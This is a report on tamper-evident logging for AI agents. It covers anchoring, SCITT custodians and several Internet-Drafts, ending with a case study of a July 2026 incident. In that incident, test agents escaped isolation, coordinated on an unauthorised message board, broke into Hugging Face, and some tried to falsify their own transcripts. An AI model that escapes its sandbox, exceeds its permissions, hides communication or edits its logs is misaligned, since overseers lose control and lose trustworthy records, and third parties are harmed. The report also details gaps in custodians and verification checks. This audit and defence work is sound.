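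A timestamping authority would probably have done as well as the blockchain in the fork test. If the customer had held an RFC 3161 token for each R_t, the second history's roots would not have matched those tokens. A free public service might have issued the 1,000 tokens, with dates accurate to about a second. A useful experiment would measure the delay, cost and outages of both methods, and then let the operator discard any evidence that only it holds.

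Bindschaedler and colleagues do not recommend a blockchain for every operator. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They also accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when an operator and its customer have already agreed on an auditor.

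## Giving every record to an outside custodian

An anchor cannot restore a log that the operator has destroyed, because the outside party holds only a hash. An operator can guard against this by sending the entries themselves to an outside custodian while its agents work. If the operator later edits or deletes its own copy, a verifier can ask the custodian for the original.

### Signed statements and receipts

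A standard architecture for such deposits has existed since June 2026, when the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, published RFC 9943. In it, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). They wrote it for software suppliers, who sign statements about their products, such as a list of components or a test result. It works as follows:

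1. The supplier, as issuer, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules a statement has to meet. It must put these rules in its own log too, so that an auditor can repeat the checks later.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log.
4. It returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof.
5. A verifier checks the receipt with the service's public key, without having to contact the service.

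The sample receipt in the standard covers the last statement in a log of eight, and its inclusion proof has three hashes. Certificate Transparency follows the same pattern, with certificate authorities as the issuers.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer can register a false statement or withhold some statements. They advise verifiers to reject any statement that has no receipt from a service they trust. This works for software, because a buyer can refuse to install a product without a receipt, but it works less well for an agent's actions, because the customer may not know about an unregistered action.

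### Emirdag's version for AI agents

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies the architecture to agent logs. The operator is the issuer, and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service. The Internet-Draft dates from April 2026 and expires on 15 October. No later version seems to have appeared, and in July the IETF's public record still listed only this first one.

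The operator must send one record for every "material" action, meaning one that does any of the following:

- transfers money or financial instruments
- creates, changes or ends a contract
- reads, changes or sends data that the law protects
- makes a decision that materially affects a person's rights or interests
- changes an outside system in a way that is hard to undo

The list is not exhaustive, and the draft recommends recording anything with effects that outsiders could observe. The third item covers an agent deleting a table of customers' personal data, but an operator could argue that no item covers an agent deleting the operator's own test results.

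Each record gets a chained hash. Write C_n for the hash of the content of record n, t_n for the time of the action in milliseconds, and a for the agent's identifier. Then:

K_n = H(C_n ‖ K_{n−1} ‖ t_n ‖ a)

For the first record, 32 zero bytes take the place of the previous hash. The operator puts all four inputs in a header outside the content, so someone who isn't allowed to read the content can still check the chain. The operator's signature covers both the header and the content.

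Before admitting a record, the custodian checks its format, signature, sequence number and link to the previous record. It then returns a receipt, signed with its own key, that contains the record's identifier, chained hash, sequence number and time of admission. Each receipt therefore anchors the log up to that record.

### The 300-second rule

The custodian must reject any record that the operator submits more than 300 seconds after capture. This limits an honest operator's unanchored records to about the last five minutes.

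A dishonest operator can get around the rule because its own software writes the capture time. Suppose the operator learns at 14:30 that its agent deleted a table at 14:10:30, and it has sent the custodian nothing since 14:10. It can add a false approval, give the record a capture time of 14:29 and submit it. The draft requires the capture time to be no earlier than the action but sets no limit on the delay between them. The custodian would see a 20-minute gap followed by records with suspiciously long delays, but no rule requires it to reject them. If the operator normally sends each record within seconds, it has much less opportunity to do this, because the custodian will probably have the true record before anyone at the company knows about the deletion.

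The rule also causes trouble for honest operators. If the custodian is offline for ten minutes, the oldest waiting records will be too old to submit, and the operator cannot skip them without leaving a gap. The operator would have to give them new capture times and sign them again, as a dishonest operator would.

### A check that omits the custodian

The draft gives verifiers a four-step check:

1. Hash the content and compare the result with C_n in the header.
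2. Recompute K_n and compare it with the chained hash in the header.
3. Check the operator's signature.
4. Check that the sequence number is one higher than that of the previous record.

A record that passes all four steps counts as "verified", but so would a record from a log that the operator had replaced entirely. The four steps don't check the custodian's signature on the receipt or compare the chained hash in the receipt with the one in the record. The verifier needs to do both, because the receipt is the only part of the evidence that the operator cannot produce alone.

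### Gaps in the numbering

A missing record leaves a gap in the sequence numbers only if it already had a number. Emirdag writes that such a gap is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the capture software. But the draft allows either the operator's software to number records before sending them or the custodian to number them on arrival. If the custodian numbers them, a record that never arrives leaves no gap, because the next record gets the number it would have had.

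Suppose the deletion should be record 7,830:

| What happens to the record | What the custodian has | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears before anyone numbers it | the next action as 7,830 | no |
| It disappears after the operator's software numbers and chains it | 7,831, with a link to a record it never received | yes |
| The same, but the operator renumbers and re-signs the later records | the next action as 7,830 | no |
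| The operator deletes its copy after submitting it | the true 7,830 | no, and the record survives |

The draft also relies on a hardware security module, a device that holds the operator's signing key and does not let anyone copy it. This protects the key from theft, but the device will sign whatever the operator's software sends it. Numbering can therefore expose an accidental loss, or the deletion of waiting records by an intruder who cannot get new ones signed, but not an operator that suppresses a record before submission.

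Each identifier has its own chain, so an operator can also avoid gaps by running an agent under an identifier it never registers. As with parallel logs, the customer's contract would have to list the identifiers.

### The chain as an inclusion proof

According to Emirdag, the chained hash in a receipt provides "the same structural guarantee as a Merkle tree inclusion proof". This is nearly true for a single receipt. The custodian has signed K_7830, so a customer with the receipt and the record can show that the custodian admitted this exact record at this position.

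The two differ when the customer wants to show that a later receipt covers the same record. Suppose the log has grown to a million records and the newest receipt is for number 999,999. To get from K_7830 to K_999999, the verifier needs the content hash and time of each of the 992,169 records after number 7,830. At 40 bytes each, that is almost 40 megabytes, compared with 640 bytes for a Merkle proof. The longer proof also gives the customer the exact times of nearly a million other actions, while a Merkle proof contains no times.

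Without such a link, the customer cannot tell whether the record is still in the log that the custodian shows to others. A hash chain alone does not stop a custodian from building two chains and signing receipts for both. Birkholz and colleagues require services to prevent this, and Emirdag writes that SCITT guarantees two verifiers cannot see different versions of one chain. To detect a second chain, however, verifiers would have to compare receipts or ask countersigning witnesses to compare them.

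The draft's receipts also do not yet have the format that SCITT requires. The IETF's (2026) slides for a July meeting of the SCITT working group list a companion standard, RFC 9942, that defines how to encode Merkle proofs in receipts. Emirdag plans to register the hash chain as an alternative in a later version. A simpler option would be for the custodian to build a Merkle tree over the chained hashes, which would give customers short proofs without changing the operator's software.

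### Who watches the custodian

The draft requires a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. It acknowledges that the guarantees are void if the operator and the custodian are the same party, and that even if they are separate companies, they could collude to invent, suppress or alter records. A verifier who relies only on that custodian's receipts would not notice.

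The draft does not specify who pays the custodian. If the operator pays, the custodian has a reason to keep the operator happy, even if it has no interest in a particular agent. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, also has a commercial interest. In *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026), it offers the record format under a free licence but keeps its custody infrastructure proprietary.

Customers can reduce their dependence on the custodian in three ways:

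- **Keep the receipts.** A custodian cannot replace a record without contradicting any receipt it has already signed for it. As with timestamp tokens, the customer needs its own copy.
- **Use several custodians.** SCITT lets an issuer register the same statement with more than one service. All of them would have to join the operator in a fraud. The operator should number the records itself in this case, because two custodians might number them differently.
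- **Anchor the custodian's log.** Fassbender points out that SCITT takes its times from the service's own log, so the service can delay entries or backdate them within limits. If the custodian regularly anchors its root elsewhere, verifiers can check its log in the same way as an operator's.

### Two numbers, a root or every record

halo-record's witness receives much less than Emirdag's custodian. According to halo-record's own page, it stores only the number of records and the hash at the head of the chain. A Merkle root with its log size is about as small, but it allows short proofs. The table compares the three designs for an agent that acts once a second for a year, with hourly anchors in the first two.

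| | Two numbers | Merkle root | Every signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outside party receives | record count and last hash | root and log size | the record of each material action |
| What survives if the operator destroys its log | the lost log's size, hash and date | the same, plus entries whose proofs customers kept | every record the custodian admitted |
| What the outside party learns | the number of actions between anchors | the same, unless the operator hides the size | the time and type of each action, the tools and the result |
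| Data sent in a year | about 350 kilobytes | about 350 kilobytes, plus up to 7 megabytes of consistency proofs | up to about 63 gigabytes |

Even a full set of Emirdag's records might not show what the agent did. The required fields contain hashes of the agent's input and output, and of what each tool received and returned, but readable summaries are optional. If the operator destroys its log, the custodian might be able to show that the agent called a database tool at 14:10:30 and that the call changed something, but not what the command was. The minimum record also does not show whether anyone approved the action, because the fields for permissions and the customer's intent are optional. A customer who wants this protection should insist on those fields and readable summaries.

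### What the custodian learns

In halo-record's demonstration, a fictional vendor keeps a separate chain for each of two customers, so the witness can tell from the record counts how much the agent does for each. An operator can prevent this by combining all its customers in one tree, or by hashing the log size and some random bytes together with the root. With hashing, the witness would learn only when the anchors arrive, but it could no longer check that the log keeps growing.

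A custodian learns far more. Emirdag warns that the headers alone reveal when and how often an agent acts, and how much it does. If an online shop's agent handles payments, the custodian can count the shop's sales by the hour. If competing trading firms use the same custodian, it can see when each firm is active. The content also reveals tool names, the country whose law applies and, if the operator fills in the optional fields, the client's identity. Anyone who broke into the custodian's systems would get this information for all its customers.

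SCITT lets an issuer encrypt its statements or register only their hashes. Emirdag's custodian must be able to read the content to check that it has the right fields. A better compromise for many operators would be to deposit encrypted content and give the customer a key. The content would survive if the operator destroyed its log, and the custodian would see only the headers.

Sensitive values can sometimes be recovered even if they are removed before signing. For payments, credit decisions and access to protected data, each record must contain at least one "redaction receipt", which holds the hash of a removed value. The format does not include a random salt, so a custodian can find a short value by hashing every possibility. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a minute.

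The custodian must also store the records so that nobody can delete them, but data protection law may give a person the right to have their data erased. The draft leaves the custodian to resolve this conflict.

### Storage and delay

Emirdag gives no prices, but another Internet-Draft allows a rough estimate of storage. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a format for agent logs and estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. At 2,000 bytes, one action a second produces 173 megabytes a day, or 63 gigabytes a year. Sharif expects compression to shrink such data to between a fifth and a tenth of its size. Storage would therefore cost little, and most of a custodian's fee would probably cover security, staff and legal liability.

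Delay could matter more, because if the custodian assigns the record numbers, the operator must wait for each reply before completing the next record. Sharif estimates that a request to a timestamping authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. If a custodian takes as long, one agent can register between 5 and 20 actions a second. The operator of a faster agent would have to number the records itself and send them in the background.

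### External timestamps in Sharif's draft

Sharif designed the Agent Audit Trail as a log that the operator can keep itself and supplement with outside evidence. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, adds an optional field for a token from an RFC 3161 timestamping authority. The draft recommends these tokens at "trust level" L3 and above, on a scale from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4. At L3, the agent and the other party have verified each other's identity. This is an odd basis for the recommendation, because a weakly identified agent that handles large payments needs a reliable date at least as much as a well-identified one that books meeting rooms.

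The draft does not specify which data the authority should timestamp. The token goes inside the record, so it cannot cover the finished record, and two programs could reasonably hash different parts. A customer should agree with the operator on what the token covers before relying on these dates. The draft's seven-step procedure for checking a log also skips the tokens, so a verifier has to check them separately.

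At the end of each session, the software also hashes together the hashes of all the session's earlier records. Sharif recommends storing this session hash in a separate append-only system, such as a blockchain or a timestamping authority. That protects finished sessions, but if a session runs from noon to midnight at one action a second, the operator can edit any of its 43,200 entries until midnight. The sessions also aren't linked to one another, so an operator could discard a bad session before anchoring it.

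Sharif also describes an arrangement close to Emirdag's, in which the operator has a searchable copy of the log and someone else has an append-only copy. They compare copies hourly or daily. Sharif suggests that a compliance team or an outside auditor hold the second copy. A compliance team works for the operator, so its copy would help the operator catch a dishonest employee but would do little to convince a customer that the operator hasn't altered the log.

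Like Emirdag's records, Sharif's contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. For high-risk systems, the draft also requires the software to write a record of the authorisation before the agent moves money or changes anything outside itself. The operator could then deposit that record with a custodian before the action takes place.

### Who is adopting these designs

There is little evidence so far that operators use any of them. Help Net Security quotes Kuan saying that halo-record's adopters are "mostly engineers and security researchers kicking the tires". He says that vendors volunteer because such a log "closes deals" and that insurers are starting to ask about tamper evidence, but he names no insurer. His hosted witness was open only for early access.

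When Kuan presented the tool on the forum Hacker News in *Show HN*, under the username brian_kuan, a reader asked why someone who holds the whole chain could not edit and reseal it. They could, despite the claim on the project's page that a chain the operator keeps itself proves that nobody edited the records. Another reader thought the main difficulty was the lack of a well-known organisation to host a witness, and Kuan agreed. He expects customers to demand regular checkpoints as a condition of buying, and to notice if one is missing.

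SCITT itself has much stronger backing, because RFC 9943 went through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF. But that consensus covers the general architecture, which its authors illustrate with software supply chains. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft that applies it to agents, and several people did so in 2026:

- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format for recording what agents say and do, suitable for SCITT services. Birkholz is also an author of RFC 9943.
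- Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, covers the decision to allow or refuse an action. Munoz builds on Emirdag's draft and also uses a hash chain for receipts.
- Toraman (2026), in *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, offers a rival format for agents' actions.

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes another format for evidence of agents' actions. These drafts show that people want to set the standard, including some whose employers might sell products based on it. The drafts are not evidence that operators are depositing their logs.

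The drafts also overstate the legal pressure. Emirdag says Article 12 of the EU AI Act calls for "tamper-resistant logging", which it does not, and Sharif's August version still gives the old start date for the Act's logging duty. Sharif thanks independent developers who wrote "production code" for the first version of the Agent Audit Trail, but does not name them or any operator that uses their software.

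## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators later studied the agents' behaviour, working mainly from records that OpenAI had kept and selected. Their report illustrates what a verifier can establish without anchors and where anchors would have helped.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they reached it by exploiting flaws they found in Artifactory, a shared package service. They then used login credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to compromise parts of its production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. *Brief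 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

### Who held the records

| Record | Who held it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents | OpenAI | each agent's actions and reasoning |
| The message board, stored in Artifactory | OpenAI | what the agents told one another |
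| Agents' logs on an outside machine they had taken over | Hugging Face, which recovered them | the commands they ran from there |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | what reached its servers |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not yet know which model was behind them. A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the logs on the outside machine and matched them with its own logs. This mattered because the agents fully controlled that machine and could have changed what was on it.

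On 20 July, the two companies found that their records overlapped. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's online account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package service. This overlap is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and it does not depend on either company's honesty alone.

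Hugging Face's logs are much weaker evidence of why the agents broke in than of what they did. The company believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Only OpenAI had the transcripts that could support this conclusion.

### What the outside investigators received

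Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Both of their main sources came from OpenAI:

- **The message board.** OpenAI copied the relevant part of Artifactory on 20 July. The copy had about 20 million files and directories, of which the investigators worked with the 1.2 million whose names began the way the agents' messages did. An OpenAI researcher helped them check that the rest did not look like deliberate communication.
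- **The transcripts.** For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for the message board's location. The total was about 1,300.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could request more data and received it several times. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not question the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they write that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

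The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those within the limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time. Most transcripts also lacked small parts of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers had been reset, and an unknown share of the transcripts ended too early.

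To measure how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a little over 90 per cent of it. This test could not detect messages missing from both sources.

### How far they trusted the records

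OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. Wijk and colleagues documented attempts by the agents to falsify transcript evidence, which succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. These statements could both be true if the graders and the investigators received different copies. Comparing hashes of the copies would show whether they were identical, and an anchored root would show which of them were unchanged since anchoring.

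The investigators were less certain about the message board. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators had no transcripts from that later break-in, so they could not check whether those agents had changed old messages. They could not rule out a significant change, but they thought it unlikely because every attempt to edit or delete messages that they had seen had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

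There was also far too much text for three people to read. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, and warn that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The agents did make mistakes; one overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A program that compared the transcripts' hashes could have settled whether the two sets differed in a few minutes, but hashes cannot show whether a summary of a transcript is fair.

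### A counterfactual: hourly anchors

Suppose OpenAI had anchored its agents' transcripts with an outside party every hour. This hypothetical does not imply that OpenAI rewrote anything. Wijk and colleagues report no sign that it did, and in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the technology company noze says the timeline contains nothing that contradicts OpenAI's explanation.

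The dates show how long the records were in the hands of OpenAI alone (times are in UTC):

| Date | Event | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's data | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | last action that Hugging Face recovered | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its agents | 7 |
| 29 July | the outside investigators arrive | 16 |
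| 15 August | their last visit begins, with the larger set of transcripts | 33 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports | 44 |

Hourly anchoring would have produced 72 roots over the three calendar days of the attack. The 05:00 root on 11 July would have been the first to cover the leak, and the 15:00 root on 13 July would have been the first to cover the last action. Counting both, 59 roots would have covered the attack itself.

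The evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, so a single root for all of them would be most convenient. Say there were 30,000. Each hour, OpenAI would compute a root for each agent's transcript so far and hash it together with the log size. It would then build a second tree over the 30,000 results and anchor that tree's root. Fifteen hashes, or 480 bytes, would connect any one transcript to the anchor. OpenAI could therefore prove that the 1,300 transcripts had not changed since the attack, without showing anyone the rest.

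If someone had altered a transcript after the attack, the investigators could have found out by recomputing these roots. All the changes in this table are invented:

| Change | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrites the entry for the first command on a Hugging Face server, from 16:07 on 11 July | 25 July | the 16:00 root matches, and the 17:00 root fails |
| Someone adds an order to stop, dated 09:30 on 12 July, that nobody gave | 21 July | the 09:00 root on 12 July matches, and the 10:00 root fails |
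| Someone cuts off the end of a transcript after noon on 12 July | 14 August | the first root after the missing entries fails |
| An agent with administrator rights edits its own entries from 11 July | 19 July | the first root after the edited entries fails |
| An agent edits its 04:38 entry from 11 July | 04:50 the same day | every root matches |

The investigators could have detected the first four changes whether someone made them one day or 44 days after the attack. The last change would have escaped detection because the entry had not yet been anchored. These agents could do a lot in an hour. noze reports 7,677 recovered actions for 11 July, an average of 320 an hour. Within 26 minutes of the first leak, an agent had posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board.

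Anchors would also have helped with the missing times. If the recording software had added each action to the transcript as it happened, the investigators could have placed every action between two hourly roots. An hourly range is less precise than a timestamp, but they would not have had to rely on a method checked against only 20 actions.

OpenAI could also have given the investigators the full list of 30,000 hashes, which is under a megabyte and reveals nothing readable. The investigators could have checked the list against the anchor, then requested the transcripts of randomly chosen agents outside OpenAI's search to test whether it had missed any participants. If 5 per cent of those agents had taken part, a random sample of 100 would have had more than a 99 per cent chance of including at least one participant. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have access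 to complete transcripts, and such a list would help them check that they had received the right ones.

### What the roots would not have settled

These anchors would have covered the commands that the agents used to post messages, but not the message board itself, which was not part of any agent's transcript. If an agent had edited an old message on 19 July, the investigators could have compared the board with the anchored command and found the original wording. This would have removed most of their doubt about the board, but only for messages whose commands were in the transcripts.

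Agents also communicated outside that board, through an external service, datasets on Hugging Face and another part of Artifactory. The investigators believe these channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages. Hourly roots could not have confirmed this, because a root covers only messages that were logged.

The falsified parts of the transcripts would have passed every check if the software captured the false version. The investigators found the cases they know about by reading the transcripts, and describe those cases as obvious.

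Anchors also could not have recovered activity that the software never recorded, but they could have shown when a gap arose. If an agent's anchored log size was larger than the transcript OpenAI later supplied, the missing entries had been recorded and then lost. If the sizes matched, the entries had never been recorded, as one would expect if a container reset had interrupted the recording.

The agents' logs also don't show what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, which is where the company had the most at stake. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and its response was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. To check OpenAI's account, an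 outsider would need records of the alerts and of the staff's messages and decisions. An operator that wants its account of an incident to be credible should anchor those records too.

### Brömme's proposal

Brömme cites the incident as the reason for his "black box for agentic processes", which he proposed on 3 September, eight days after the reports. He argues that evidence about agents should not exist only as editable records in a place that the agents can influence. His design has six steps: capture an event, put it in canonical form, hash it, anchor the hash, issue a certificate that links the anchor to the event's details, and verify the record later.

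The proposal covers messages between agents, exchanges between agents and people, and calls to outside tools. In Brömme's main example, one agent finds a fault in a cloud system, another recommends a fix, an analyst approves it, and a third agent carries it out. The organisation anchors the finding, the handover, the recommendation, the approval, the exact command and the result. An auditor can later check the original records to see whether the approval came before the command and whether the command matched what the analyst approved.

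Brömme distinguishes an intact record, which has not changed since the operator anchored it, from an authentic one, which also comes from the agent or person it names and shows what happened. A transcript of the July incident that had been falsified before it was anchored would be intact but not authentic.

He suggests several ways to make records more authentic, including signed events, keys held in hardware, and separate staff for running the agents and for anchoring. Several parties could also share a signing key so that none could sign alone, but he points out that this achieves little if all the shares are in the same compromised environment. The concern is realistic after July, when agents took over shared infrastructure at OpenAI.

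Brömme's rule of leaving only routine events to batches would have been hard to apply to the message board. The rule depends on recognising important events, but the agents posted their messages through a service meant for installing software. A program that sorted events by type would probably have classed the posts as routine tool requests, not as messages between agents. Batches would still have preserved the posts if the software had captured them.

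The design is better suited to showing when an organisation learned of an incident. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning of certain security incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of them, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A company that misses a deadline has a reason to claim it discovered the incident later than it did. Brömme suggests that anchored records of detection and later decisions could help an auditor establish the order of events.

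Nobody has tested the proposal. Brömme says his paper does not evaluate performance or security, and his cloud example is only an illustration. He claims only that anchoring could have made it harder, in the July incident, to rewrite records captured before the tampering. A good first test would be to anchor the logs of a similar evaluation, give a second team administrator rights and ask it to change the history unnoticed.

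### What OpenAI plans to do

OpenAI's plan after the incident covers stronger isolation, monitoring of the models' reasoning, changes to training and a more centralised incident response, but it does not include anchoring agents' logs with an outside party. Brömme names no leading developer that anchors its agents' logs. Neither document is a survey of the industry, so Anthropic, Google or another developer might anchor theirs.

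OpenAI had good reason to put monitoring first. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anchors would not have stopped them. But the monitoring records also belong to OpenAI. Its report recommends several independent controls for each security objective and assumes that models may attack the controls themselves. A log that only OpenAI can vouch for does not meet that standard. Sending an hourly Merkle root to an organisation such as METR would come closer, without disclosing any of the technical details that OpenAI removed from the investigators' report.
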